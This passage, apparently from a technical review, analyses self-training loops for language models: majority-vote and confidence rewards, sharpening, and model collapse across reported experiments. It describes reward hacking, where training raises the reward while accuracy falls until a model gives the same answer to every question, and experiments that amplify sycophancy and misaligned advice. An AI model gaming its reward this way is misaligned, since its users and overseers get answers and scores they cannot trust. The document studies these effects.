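The second assumption is too weak as stated, because a probability can rise in every round and still level off at, say, 0.7. The proof uses a stronger version, in which each update covers at least a fixed fraction of the distance to the best model. Ding's average dynamics don't satisfy this version, because the fraction shrinks to zero as the probability approaches 1. The probability still converges to 1, but the remaining distance falls roughly as one over the number of rounds, which is much slower than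 geometric convergence. Even under the stronger assumption, the theorem's rate, e^(−1/β), applies only if every update covers the whole distance.

If the developer keeps the original model as the reference throughout and the majority stays the same, the odds can rise to at most e^(1/β) times their original value. With β = 1, a probability of 0.6 can rise no higher than 0.803. With β = 0.005, a value that He and colleagues tried, the factor is e²⁰⁰, so the limit has no practical effect.

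With small groups, the majority can change from one vote to the next. At p = 0.6, a vote of three picks B 35% of the time. The average update still favours A, but a run of votes for B can take p below 0.5, after which the average update favours B. The loop still ends near certainty, and A is more likely to win but not guaranteed to. With steps of 0.1, a diffusion approximation gives B roughly a 5% chance of winning from p = 0.6 and about a 37% chance from p = 0.52. With steps of 0.01, B's chance from p = 0.52 falls to about 15%.

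The theorem also treats each prompt separately, but prompts share the model's weights, so training on one can change the favoured token for another.

### Rewards for confidence

A vote needs several answers that a program can compare, but other internal rewards use the model's probabilities directly. The table follows the formulas that He and colleagues collected. Its last column shows how one full update changes the probabilities before rescaling.

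| Reward | What a response earns | Effect of a full update |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1 if its answer is the most frequent, otherwise 0 | multiplies the majority answer by e^(1/β) |
| Answer probability | the total probability of its final answer | multiplies by exp(reward/β) |
| Response probability | the product of its token probabilities | multiplies by exp(reward/β) |
| Mean log-probability | the average log-probability of its L tokens | raises the probability to the power 1 + 1/(βL) |
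| Low token entropy | minus the average entropy of the next-token distributions along the way | favours responses that pass through contexts where the model is confident |
| Self-certainty | the average KL divergence of a uniform distribution from those distributions | favours the same kind of response |
| Probability gap | the average lead of the top token over the second, within the answer | favours answers whose tokens have a clear favourite |

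The first four rewards favour responses to which the model already assigns high probability. Entropy and self-certainty work less directly. If a response is a single token, A and B earn the same entropy reward, because entropy depends on the whole distribution and not on which token is drawn. Such a reward can only favour tokens that lead to later contexts where the model is confident. If the developer instead lowers the entropy itself by gradient descent, the push on z is p(1 − p)z, which has the same sign as F and, like F, shrinks near certainty.

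The formulas also explain some side effects that He and colleagues observed when they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small language model, with five of these rewards. Multiplying token probabilities penalises length, and the model rewarded for response probability gave shorter and shorter answers. Averaging over tokens removes that penalty, but repeating predictable text can then raise the average. Both the entropy reward and the mean log-probability reward produced repetition. The model degraded more slowly with majority voting and self-certainty.

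### Sharpening as a way to extract hidden knowledge

These loops can sometimes improve a model even though they use no outside information. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, give a computational explanation. A model can easily calculate the probability of a given response, but finding its most probable response can be intractable. Training can do this search in advance and store the result in the weights.

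They define sharpening as any process that shifts a model towards responses with a high self-reward, a score that depends only on the original model. Their main example of a self-reward is the log-probability of the whole response. A model is (ε, δ)-sharpened if it gives the original model's most probable response a probability of at least 1 − δ, on all but a fraction ε of prompts. With this self-reward, the best model for the objective with the KL penalty is the original distribution raised to the power 1 + 1/β. This is the temperature map applied to whole responses, so β = 4 corresponds to a temperature of 0.8.

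Applying the map to whole responses can give a different result from applying it token by token. Suppose a response starts with A with probability 0.6 and with B with probability 0.4. A has two equally likely continuations, so each of those complete responses has probability 0.30. B has one continuation with probability 0.9, so that complete response has probability 0.36. A loop that samples each token at a low temperature moves towards A, while one that sharpens the distribution over whole responses moves towards B. Greedy decoding is guaranteed to find the most probable response only if that response has more than half of the probability.

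Huang and colleagues also analyse a sharpening method that samples N responses per prompt and fine-tunes on the most probable one. The number of samples it needs grows with the average of 1/π(y*), where π(y*) is the original probability of the best response. If that probability is 1%, 1/π(y*) is 100, and a response with a probability of one in a million is practically out of reach. Their analysis of a reinforcement-learning method also requires the best response to lead the runner-up by some margin, because a tiny difference in reward is hard to learn, but picking the best of N does not need this margin.

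The account assumes that the most probable response is a useful one, as Huang and colleagues state openly. They found some support for this assumption. On a set of mathematics problems, Phi3.5-Mini's correct responses tended to be more probable than its incorrect ones. Picking the most probable of 50 samples also often beat greedy decoding across seven models and six tasks.

### Correct and incorrect favourites

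None of the formulas depends on which answer is correct. Swapping A and B only swaps their roles in the majority map and the push F, so a wrong answer with probability 0.6 grows exactly as fast as a right one with the same probability. Hwang and Hwang prove that even exploration terms cannot correct a wrong majority if those terms treat all answers alike.

The effect on accuracy therefore depends on how often the model's initial favourite is correct. Take ten independent prompts with two possible answers each, and suppose that the correct answer has probability 0.6 on seven of them and 0.4 on the other three. The model's average accuracy starts at 54%, and voting raises it to 70%. If the correct answer instead has probability 0.6 on only three prompts and 0.4 on the other seven, the same procedure lowers accuracy from 46% to 30%. In both cases, agreement among the model's answers rises to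 100%.

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 mathematics problems, with the mean log-probability reward. On 22 problems, training only strengthened the initial preference, whether it was right or wrong. On the other three, the greedy answer changed, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong. Such changes do not require knowing the correct answer. In the example with A and B, sharpening whole responses also changes the greedy choice, because the most probable response starts with the less probable token. On the two problems where the answer became right, the sample with the highest reward was usually correct during training, even though the greedy answer was wrong at first.

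Training a model on the tokens it favours can improve it substantially when those tokens are good. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-Instruct on its own unchecked solutions, one for each of about 10,000 programming problems, and its accuracy on the benchmark LiveCodeBench v6 rose from 42.4% to 55.3%. Changing only the original model's decoding temperature gave between 41.3% and 43.5%. They sampled the solutions with truncation, which discards the least probable tokens at each step. They suggest that many positions in a program allow only one sensible token, which the model already ranks first, but that it also gives some probability to a long list of wrong ones. Training on truncated samples removes much of that list and keeps several options open where more than one approach could work.

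## What repeated fine-tuning on own text does to real language models

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further, usually on a much smaller set of text. Several researchers have repeatedly fine-tuned language models on text the models had just generated, without any vote or reward for agreement. Some of the models eventually repeated a single phrase, a few eventually produced noise, and others kept the same style for twenty rounds. Much of the difference in results comes from how much text each round used, how the researchers sampled it, and which weights each round started from.

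### Early experiments on small models

The blog post *Training models on their own outputs* reports runs from 2021 with GPT-2. In each round, the model generated 4,000 tokens and trained on them for one epoch (one pass through the data). The author estimated the entropy of the output by generating 200 sentences, summing the token log-probabilities in each, and negating the average of those sums. A low value means that the model puts most of its probability on a few outputs.

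At temperatures below 1, GPT-2 soon began repeating the same text, and at a temperature of 1 it tended to do so eventually. Above 1, some runs jumped to very high entropy and stayed there, producing noise. This happened more often at higher temperatures. The author had few runs, stopped most of them once they seemed stuck, and hesitated to draw firm conclusions.

The temperature map predicts that repeated training at a sampling temperature above 1 drives a model toward noise, and a large vocabulary speeds this up. Suppose a model gives one token a probability of 99% and spreads the remaining 1% evenly over 50,000 others, about the size of GPT-2's vocabulary. If the developer samples a very large batch at a temperature of 1.25 and refits the model to it each round, the combined share of the unlikely tokens rises to 18% in the first round, 72% in the second and 95% in the third. If there were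 only one unlikely token instead of 50,000, its share would rise from 1% to only 2.5% in the first round.

In the map, however, every run above a temperature of 1 moves towards noise, while the blog post reports that this happens only with some probability. With a batch of 4,000 tokens, chance has a large effect. According to the blog post, once a loop such as "I have a cat I have a cat" gets into the training data, the model produces it more often in the next round. If a loop fills most of the batch early on, few other tokens remain for a high temperature to spread.

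Herel and Mikolov (2024), in *Collapse of Self-Trained Language Models*, trained GPT-2 on much smaller batches, each a single sequence of 200 tokens that the model had just generated. They sampled at a temperature of 0.8 from the 500 most probable tokens, and stopped when the model collapsed into repetition or reached 1,000 steps. In their example run, the text was still mostly coherent at step 50, although it repeated a sentence. By step 100 it kept returning to one phrase about a "final" release, and the run ended at step 133, after about 27,000 generated tokens.

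GPT-2's loss on the generated text fell almost to zero, meaning it could predict its own repetitions nearly perfectly. Its loss on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles, kept rising. Higher learning rates made the collapse faster. Both results agree with the simple maps, in which the favoured token's probability approaches 1 at a speed that depends on the step size.

The maps don't include the size of the network, but Herel and Mikolov found that larger versions of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters, collapsed sooner. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) reports a similar effect over ten rounds, measured by perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy loss, so a perplexity of 100 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely tokens. When a single model trained on its own output, perplexity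 on the original text rose more in the later rounds for larger models, and a larger data set reduced perplexity only slightly. A possible reason for the effect of model size is that a larger network fits each batch more closely, which would act like a bigger step.

In *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023) trained a new model with 10.6 million parameters from scratch in each of 50 rounds, rather than fine-tuning an existing one. This comes close to a refit. The data were 10,000 logic expressions, such as "not ( True and False )", all evaluating to true. The models sampled at a temperature of 0.8. Because a program can check such expressions, they could measure correctness and diversity separately.

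When each round replaced all the data, the number of distinct expressions the models produced fell from about 400 in round 15 to fewer than ten in round 21 and just one by round 39. Briesch and colleagues also write that in extreme cases this collapse takes fewer than ten rounds. Replacing only a quarter of the data in each round still removed all diversity within 50 rounds, while replacing a tenth reduced it by 68%. They ran most settings only once.

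The loop strengthened whichever kind of expression was in the majority, true or false. About 80% of the first model's expressions were true, and by round 6 all of them were. When the original data contained only false expressions, the share of false ones dropped by about 20% and then rose to 100% in the same way. If we treat truth as a single two-way choice, the temperature map takes a share of 80% to 98.6% in five rounds, which is close to the observed speed. Of five runs that started from an even mixture, one moved quickly towards true expressions, one quickly towards false ones and one slowly towards true ones, while two stayed balanced for all ten rounds. Runs that start near an unstable fixed point should scatter like this.

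### Loss of variety in newer experiments

*Mitigating Model Collapse through Dreaming Learning* (Benati, Londei and colleagues, 2026) compared two sampling temperatures in a loop that kept all the earlier data. An LSTM, an older type of neural network for text, was trained on three novels and then on a growing pool of its own samples. The loss on other novels rose by 0.0087 per round at a temperature of 0.7, and about 90 times more slowly at a temperature of 1. The urn models predict this difference, since a growing pool nearly stops random drift but only slows sharpening.

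Benati and colleagues also ran 15 rounds with a 124-million-parameter GPT-2, first fine-tuned on WikiText-2. In each round, they generated a new corpus from the model at a temperature of 0.8 and retrained the model on it. By the last round, perplexity on the real WikiText-2 had reached about 1,960, averaged over five random seeds. A model can predict human text this badly and still assign high probability to its own text, because it gives tiny probabilities to words it no longer produces. Benati and colleagues point out that they tested only temperatures of 0.7, 0.8 and 1, in different settings, so they have not measured how the loop behaves just below 1.

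Modern chat models can lose variety too. In *No Model Required*, Mitchell (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for six rounds. In each round, the model wrote 80 documents on 40 topics, a program picked 40 of the documents at random, and the model trained on those, starting from its latest weights. Mitchell measured variety by estimating entropy from the text alone. The estimate uses the shortest upcoming stretch of words at each position in a document that has not occurred earlier. Repeated phrases make these stretches longer, which lowers the estimated entropy.

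By the sixth round, the estimate had fallen to 0.79 bits per word, and the documents repeated many phrases. In a parallel run, Mitchell trained on the 40 documents with the highest estimates instead of a random 40. That run ended at 1.43 bits per word, with 42% more distinct three-word sequences. The difference is statistically significant across documents, but Mitchell did only one run of each kind, so repeating the experiment could give a different gap.

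### Which features of the text grow and which die

A fall in entropy doesn't show which features of the text have been lost. In *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language — It Restructures It*, Liu (2026) counted 17 features of grammar and punctuation in the output of five models: GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and three sizes of Pythia, from 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In each round, Liu generated 3,000 texts of 256 tokens (768,000 tokens in total) and trained the latest weights on them for one epoch. Ten rounds gave eleven generations, counting the original model. Liu sampled at a temperature of 0.9, removed the least probable tokens, and applied a repetition penalty, which lowers the probability of tokens that the text already contains.

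The table gives the changes in GPT-2's output between the first and the last generation.

| Feature | Change in frequency |
|---|---|
| Connectives such as "however" and "moreover" | +126% |
| Regular past tense (verbs in -ed) | +80% |
| Hedges such as "perhaps" | +44% |
| Em dashes | +29% |
| Sentences starting with "And", "But" or "So" | +19% |
| Relative clauses | −28% |
| Irregular past tense | −52% |
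| Subjunctives | −53% |
| Passive voice | −56% |
| Parentheses | −57% |
| Semicolons | −64% |
| Question marks | −92% |
| Exclamation marks | −99% |

Random drift cannot explain changes this large. In a separate sampling test, GPT-2 produced about one exclamation mark per thousand tokens. At that rate, a round would contain nearly 800, and chance alone would typically change that count by about a tenth over ten rounds. Further training alone cannot explain the changes either, because the features hardly changed when Liu fine-tuned GPT-2 on fresh human text for the same number of rounds.

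Liu's explanation is structural depth, the number of nested grammatical relations that a feature requires. "However" needs none, while a passive or a question needs two. Across all five models, the speed of decline correlated more strongly with depth (0.54) than with the feature's initial frequency (0.23). For GPT-2 alone, the correlation with depth was 0.37, which is not statistically significant with 17 features. Three shorter GPT-2 runs with different random seeds gave correlations of 0.09 to 0.18.

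The evidence that connectives and hedges increase is also stronger than the evidence that deeper structures disappear. In Pythia-2.8B, surface features more than quadrupled on average, while features that need an embedded clause or similar structure fell by only 3%, and subjunctives rose by 4%. In Pythia-1.4B, question marks increased by 44% and parentheses by 723% because the model's output drifted toward the style of an internet forum.

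A shift in genre could explain part of the pattern. The first few words of a text largely determine whether it will be an essay or a conversation, and if repeated fine-tuning strengthens the model's preference for one genre, many features change together. Liu's 32 prompts were all openings of plain statements, which favour essays. Liu accepts that this may exaggerate the loss of questions and exclamations, but notes that the overall correlation with depth is slightly stronger without them.

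The results also depended on the decoding rule. With a temperature of 0.7 and tighter truncation, nearly every feature declined over five rounds, including the connectives. With plain sampling at a temperature of 1, surface features fell by about 11% and clause-level features by 26.5%. The simple theory does not predict the declines under plain sampling, because the average update there is zero. But that result is for a single gradient step on fresh samples, and Liu took many steps on each batch with AdamW, an optimizer that rescales every step and slightly shrinks the weights.

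GPT-2's perplexity on its own text fell from 41 to 13, so the text became more predictable. But the number of distinct words per hundred rose from 89 to 98, the opposite of what Herel and Mikolov saw in the same kind of model. The repetition penalty is a likely reason for the rise. It removes repeated words from the training data, so the model learns to avoid them a little more each round, just as it learns to favour its most probable tokens when the temperature is low. Liu does not report a run that removes only the penalty, so this is a guess.

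### Traits that persist or fade

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, studied behaviours instead of words. An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further, so the title means that the models are mostly near a fixed point. They tested seven traits: mystical bliss, hopelessness, superstitious optimism, sycophancy, misanthropy, bad advice of the kind a misaligned model might give, and pessimism about NVIDIA shares.

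For each trait, the experiment started with a seed model, made by fine-tuning an initial model on a small set of examples. The seed model answered questions about everyday dilemmas, and a fresh copy of the initial model was trained on those answers. That copy then produced the answers used to train another fresh copy, and so on, so only text passed from one round to the next. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, rated how strongly each model's answers to 12 test questions showed the trait, on a scale from 1 to 100.

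A run counted as amplification if its score was at least 15 points above the seed model's in any round from the fourth onward. Roe and colleagues chose 15 points to stay above the noise in the scoring. The criterion is rough, because a 90-point rise on just two of the 12 questions is enough to meet it, and a seed model that scores above 85 can never meet it. Roe and colleagues acknowledge that 12 questions cannot cover every way a trait might show.

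The results were erratic when there was little training data. With 24 seed examples and 30 or 40 answers per round, superstitious optimism grew in Qwen3-4B-Instruct, but with 26 seed examples it faded almost to zero by the sixth round. With 250 or 1,000 answers per round, bliss stayed roughly constant, and with enough seed examples it lasted for at least 20 rounds.

Four models were also trained on free-form documents instead of answers. Of 270 such runs, 12 met the criterion for amplification: five for bliss, five for pessimism about NVIDIA and two for misaligned behaviour.

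Amplification was hard to reproduce. In 170 repeats of amplified question-and-answer settings with new random seeds but the same seed model, 43 runs amplified again. When the seed model was also retrained, only one of 170 did. The second figure is low partly because a retrained seed model often lacked the trait altogether and had nothing to amplify. Small changes in the seed data could have a large effect on the starting point. For hopelessness, going from 14 to 16 seed examples took the seed model from the 5% threshold to the 40% threshold. With the original seed models, 20 of 30 hopelessness runs amplified again.

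Many of the amplified models were no longer coherent. The superstitious one ended up writing strings of lucky emojis, and hopeless ones repeated "I'm sorry" or echoed the prompt. In such cases the high score may reflect collapse more than a strengthened belief, because a repeated phrase that happens to express the trait gets a high score every time.

### Restarting from the initial model

The slope test helps explain why traits fade when every round restarts from the initial model. Suppose the initial model scores 5, the seed model scores 45, and training moves the score 90% of the way from the initial model's to the batch's. The next model then scores 41 and the one after it 37.4. The slope is 0.9, so the initial model is a stable fixed point. The slope is the same when a fixed reference makes up a tenth of the training data. If training moves the score 99% of the way, it is still about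 38 after 20 rounds. Larger batches probably make the imitation closer, which would explain why traits lasted longer with more answers per round.

If training instead continues from the latest weights, this pull disappears because the model already matches the text it is imitating, but nothing pushes the trait upwards either. Roe and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on its own documents this way and found no significant amplification. With continued weights, 16 of 30 repeated runs amplified hopelessness, compared with 20 of 30 with restarts.

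Direct preference optimization (DPO) did produce reliable amplification. This method trains on pairs of responses and raises the probability of the chosen one relative to the rejected one. The chosen responses came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the initial model, as if users always preferred the newest version. Each round used 40 to 160 pairs, sampled at a temperature of 0.8. When each round started from the previous round's weights, bliss and superstitious optimism grew across a wide range of settings and became extreme in some runs. Misanthropy rose moderately, and misaligned behaviour barely increased.

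This kind of training differs from imitation because each pair favors the latest model's response over the initial model's. If the latest model shows a trait more strongly, training pushes the next model further the same way. Suppose each round adds a fifth of the current distance from the initial model. A lead of 10 points then becomes 12, 14.4 and 17.3, with a slope of 1.2, until the score nears its upper limit. Restarting each round from the initial model removes the earlier gains, so the trait grows only if a single round produces more than the whole previous lead. In the experiments, restarting stopped the growth in almost all settings. The exception combined a constant learning rate with a large data set, where scores stopped rising after the second round.

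In most of the DPO runs where superstitious optimism grew, the average number of plausible next tokens increased at first and coherence scores stayed high, although sentences became much shorter. The number of plausible tokens dropped sharply only in the runs that became incoherent, so the growth was not simply sharpening.

### Why the experiments disagree

| Experiment | Training text per round | Rounds | Starting weights | Outcome |
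|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Training models on their own outputs* | 4,000 tokens | varied | latest | repetition, sometimes noise |
| Herel and Mikolov | 200 tokens | up to 1,000 | latest | repetition |
| Briesch and colleagues | 10,000 expressions | 50 | random | one expression |
| Mitchell | 40 documents | 6 | latest | repeated phrases |
| Liu | 768,000 tokens | 10 | latest | some features grow, others die |
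| Roe and colleagues, imitation only | tens to 1,000 answers | up to 20 | initial model | traits mostly persist or fade |

Experiments that start each round with fresh weights differ in which weights they return to. Roe and colleagues returned to a trained model, which already had a normal way of answering and pulled each new model towards it. Briesch and colleagues returned to random weights, which contain no knowledge of logic expressions. Their models could learn only from the latest batch, so anything missing from that batch was lost.

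The number of rounds is a poor measure of how far a loop has run. A round in Liu's experiment used almost 4,000 times as much text as one in Herel and Mikolov's. Using that much text keeps rare words from drifting randomly, but it doesn't correct for a biased decoding rule.

Prompts matter because they add outside text to every round. A model that always starts from the same prompt can end up producing the same continuation every time. Herel and Mikolov used a single prompt, whereas Roe and colleagues used prompts about many different personal problems. A model has to respond to each problem at least a little differently, which makes it harder for its outputs to converge on one text.

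The experiments also measured different things. Researchers could not tell from scores on 12 questions about a trait whether a model had lost thousands of rare words, or from perplexity on Wikipedia articles whether it had become more sycophantic. A trait can therefore stay at a fixed point while the model's vocabulary shrinks.

The simple maps best predicted the effect of the decoding rule. They predicted repetition at low temperatures, the possibility of noise at high ones, and the split between true and false expressions. They did not predict which grammatical features would grow, or explain why models of similar design moved in opposite directions and why two extra seed examples could turn growth into decay. This may be because the maps leave out the weights that different contexts share.

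## Rewarding agreement with itself: why many prompts can end with one answer

On a single prompt, a majority-vote reward pushes the model towards the answer it already gives most often. In practice, developers train the same weights on hundreds or thousands of prompts together. This usually improves the model at first, but if training goes on long enough, the model can end up giving the same answer to every question.

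### Test-time reinforcement learning

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposed test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the same questions it has to answer, without using the solutions. Each round goes as follows for every question in the batch.

1. The model samples 64 solutions, in most of their experiments at a temperature of 0.6.
2. A program extracts the final answer from each solution and takes the most frequent one as the label.
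3. The program keeps 32 of the solutions for training. A solution earns a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the label, and 0 otherwise.
4. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, divides by the standard deviation, and takes a gradient step.

If 20 of the 32 solutions agree with the label, the mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.48. Each agreeing solution then gets a weight of about +0.77 and each of the others −1.29, so the training step makes agreeing solutions more likely and the others less likely. The next round takes a new vote using the updated model. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) describes essentially the same loop under the name "self-rewarded training".

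In the first results, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on the competition problems of AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Its accuracy on GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions, fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

The result on MATH-500 is hard to explain by looking at each problem separately. Before training, a majority vote over 64 samples was right on 66.4% of the problems. If training only made the model certain of its initial majority answers, accuracy should have stopped near that figure, but it rose higher. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, conclude that training on some problems must improve the answers to others.

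### Early gains and later decline

To study longer training, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems, once with majority-vote rewards and once with rewards based on the correct answers. On three competition benchmarks, the two runs improved about equally at first, and the majority-vote run was sometimes ahead. Later, the majority-vote run's accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. This is reward hacking, in which training raises the reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure.

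They then varied the sampling temperature, the mini-batch size, the KL penalty and the number of samples per question, for five kinds of internal reward. Training eventually degraded under nearly every setting. Even a run that combined all the stabilising choices collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

The model degraded most slowly under majority voting and self-certainty, and with these two rewards it did not collapse within one pass through the data. Majority voting probably avoids the very short answers and the repetition seen with the other rewards because it compares only final answers, so being short or repetitive doesn't raise a response's reward.

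*Co-rewarding* (2025) also reports a sharp decline with majority voting, in three Qwen models trained on the MATH data set. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an extreme example. After 846 steps of majority-vote training on science problems, Qwen2.5-3B gave 0 as its final answer to both a question about a sugar solution and one about a spinning wheel, even though its reasoning had reached the correct results, 68.4 grams for the first and a formula for the second. The reward was still 1 because all the samples agreed on 0.

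### Small and large training sets

The number of training problems made a large difference. He and colleagues trained on random subsets of DAPO-17k, always for 600 steps with 32 problems per step, so each run processed 19,200 problems, counting repeats. The middle column shows this total divided by the subset size.

| Problems in the training set | Average visits per problem | Result |
|---|---|---|
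| 32 | 600 | stable |
| 128 | 150 | stable |
| 512 | 37.5 | reward hacking |
| 2,048 | 9.4 | reward hacking |
| 8,192 | 2.3 | reward hacking |
| 16,384 | 1.2 | reward hacking |

In three runs with different random seeds, training on the set of 32 never collapsed, while training on the set of 512 always did. A test-time training run on the 40 problems of AMC 2023 was also stable, and it improved accuracy on AIME 2024 as well.

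He and colleagues suggest that the model memorises the answers to a small set of problems without changing its general behaviour. After 600 steps on 32 problems, the KL divergence from the original model was only 0.057, and with 512 problems it was about twice that. But the collapse may have caused the larger divergence, so this measurement does not explain why training on more problems should lead to collapse.

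### Training on wrong majorities

He and colleagues also trained on 32 problems chosen because the model's majority answer was wrong and had more than 40% of 64 votes. Training took each label from a vote among eight answers. One or two labels were correct in a few early steps, and none were correct after step 100. Accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 still improved. In a smaller test, they trained on six problems one at a time, using a reward for confidence that mostly favoured wrong solutions. The model's greedy answers to two other problems changed from wrong to right.

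Wilson and colleagues offer an explanation based on how updates add up. A gradient update is a list of changes to the weights, and updates from different prompts are summed. The sum of 100 equally large changes is 100 times as long as one of them if they all point the same way, but only about 10 times as long if they point in unrelated directions. Errors from wrong labels on individual problems can therefore largely cancel if their directions are unrelated, while useful changes that share a direction accumulate.

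Wilson and colleagues tested this on five models by comparing the update from majority-vote labels with the update from correct labels on the same sampled responses. After correction for sampling noise, the two updates had the same direction within the margin of error. With 64 to 128 prompts in a batch, a prompt's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in its output. In the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 prompts, and they estimate that the update still increased the probability of the correct answer on 82% of them.

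The errors cancel only if they are unrelated. When Wilson and colleagues flipped up to 30% of the correct labels at random, the average direction of the update did not change. Flipping the same fraction by a common rule, which penalised the longest correct responses and rewarded the shortest incorrect ones, changed it. They measured how closely the errors aligned only at the start of training and after 10 and 20 steps, so the errors could still line up later. Training with correct labels also produced better final results than majority voting.

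The gains on wrong majorities may not reflect better reasoning. He et al. cite other work that attributes early gains to learning the expected output format, which a model can also learn from a wrong solution.

### The step of collapse as a measure of the starting model

Some models withstand this training much longer than others. The Model Collapse Step, defined by He and colleagues, is the step at which the majority-vote reward agrees with the true reward on less than 1% of responses. Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200. In a version of Qwen2.5-1.5B fine-tuned on reasoning examples, agreement stayed above 80% throughout.

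Across seven models, those that collapsed later tended to gain more from ordinary reinforcement learning with correct answers. The Model Collapse Step predicted this gain at least as well as the usual measure, pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k samples is correct. With settings chosen to hasten collapse, the seven runs took 14 to 195 steps each, and He and colleagues estimate that full training would have used 5.6 times as many tokens.

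The correlation was measured on only seven models from three families, so it may partly reflect differences between families. He and colleagues also write that the measure needs no correct answers. The training needs none, but they detect the collapse by comparing rewards with the correct answers, so the measure still requires a labelled set.

### Why separate prompts cannot explain a common answer

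If every prompt had its own weights, each would move towards its own initial majority answer, as the convergence theorem for a single prompt describes. Nothing would pull the answers to the sugar question and the wheel question towards the same number, and adding a thousand more questions would not change either answer.

The reward does not favour a common answer. A model earns the maximum if it is completely certain of its answer to every question, whether each question gets its own answer or every answer is 0. The convergence on one answer must therefore come from how training changes the model, and the most likely cause is the weights that the questions share.

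Ding studies this in a model with N problems, each with two possible answers, + and −. The log-odds of + on problem i are

zᵢ = uᵢ + λv

where uᵢ belongs to that problem alone and v is common to all of them. In a language model, v could be a bias towards a certain number or a certain format. The coupling λ is the amount by which a change of 1 in v moves every problem's log-odds.

Each update averages over a batch drawn from the N problems. Problem i appears in only a fraction of the batches, so its own parameter uᵢ moves on average by (η/N)F(zᵢ) per update, where η is the step size and F is the average push that a vote of three exerts on a single problem. The shared parameter v receives a contribution from every problem in every batch. It moves by ηλ⟨F⟩, where ⟨F⟩ is the average of F over all problems. Any movement of v then shifts the log-odds by λ times as much, so the total average change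 is

change in zᵢ = (η/N)F(zᵢ) + ηλ²⟨F⟩

The first term is each problem's own sharpening, which slows as N grows. The second is the shared push, which does not depend on N.

### How a small bias grows

Suppose that half the problems start at log-odds of +0.5 and the other half at −0.5, so the favoured answer to each has a probability of 0.62. The pushes are +0.058 and −0.058, which average to zero, so the shared parameter v doesn't change. Now suppose sampling noise shifts all the log-odds up by 0.1, to +0.6 and −0.4. The pushes become +0.067 and −0.047, which average to about +0.01, so v moves further in the direction of the shift.

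If the problems start at +2 and −2 instead, the same shift produces an average push of about −0.004, so the shift shrinks. F rises until the log-odds reach 1.32, a probability of 0.79, and then falls, so a bias shared across problems grows when the model is uncertain about them and shrinks when it is confident.

Amplification is therefore temporary, because each problem leaves the uncertain range as it sharpens. With more problems, sharpening takes longer, so the bias has more time to grow. Ding relates sharpening to the growth of the bias in a formula with the following quantities.

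| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| N | number of training problems |
| λ | strength of the coupling between each problem and the shared parameter |
| a | distance of each problem's log-odds from zero, which measures confidence |
| a₀ | value of a at the start |
| w | common shift of all the log-odds |
| F′(a) | slope of the push F at a |
| F* | largest value of the push, about 0.096 |
| δ | initial size of w, caused by sampling noise |
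| G | ln[F*/F(a₀)], which is larger when the model starts out less certain |
| Λ | total growth of ln w before the problems become confident |

In each update, a rises by (η/N)F(a), while w rises by ηλ²F′(a)w. Dividing the second rate by the first removes the step size and gives the growth of ln w for each small increase in a:

d(ln w)/da = λ²N · F′(a)/F(a)

The ratio F′/F is the derivative of ln F. Adding up the growth from a₀ to the edge of the uncertain range, where F = F*, therefore gives

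Λ = λ²N · ln[F*/F(a₀)] = λ²NG

The shift grows from δ to δe^Λ. It changes the answers of the opposing half once it reaches a size of about 1, which happens when Λ is about ln(1/δ). The critical number of problems is therefore

N_c ≈ ln(1/δ)/(λ²G)

For λ = 0.1 and a₀ = 0.5, F(a₀) = 0.0576 and G = ln(0.0962/0.0576) = 0.514. With 100 problems, Λ is 0.51, so the shift grows only 1.7-fold before the model becomes confident in its answers. With 1,000 problems, Λ is 5.1, enough for the shift to grow about 170-fold. In Ding's simulations, the threshold is Λ ≈ 2.64, or 14-fold growth, which gives N_c = 2.64/(0.01 × 0.514) ≈ 514 problems.

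This is very close to the 512 problems at which He and colleagues found reward hacking, but the match isn't meaningful, because Ding chose λ = 0.1 freely and nobody has measured the corresponding value in He and colleagues' model.

### Simulations of the many-problem model

Ding simulated the model with actual sampling, votes and random batches. At λ = 0.1 and a₀ = 0.5, half the runs collapsed at about 536 problems, close to the 514 from the formula. This match alone is weak evidence because the threshold of 2.64 comes from the same set of simulations. A single constant also roughly fits a wide range of conditions, which is stronger evidence. As λ fell from 0.28 to 0.035, N_c rose from 60 to 5,750. In runs well above the threshold, the reward reached 0.999 while accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, because every problem ended with the same answer.

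Initial confidence mattered as the formula predicts. When every problem started above log-odds of 1.32, no answer changed in any run, even with 16,384 problems. When only 30% of the problems in a mixture were uncertain, collapse still occurred, but it took about 14,700 problems. Raising the batch size from 8 to 128 with the same step size only about doubled N_c, because larger batches have less of the noise that starts the shift.

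He and colleagues fixed the number of updates at 600, whereas Ding trained on every problem the same number of times, so larger sets also received more updates. In Ding's equations, the shared shift grows at a rate that does not depend on the number of problems, N, while the problems remain uncertain. With a fixed number of updates, small sets should therefore become confident early and avoid ending with one shared answer, while beyond some size adding problems should make little difference. This fits the table of training-set sizes above, but only qualitatively.

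### Removing and restoring the shared direction

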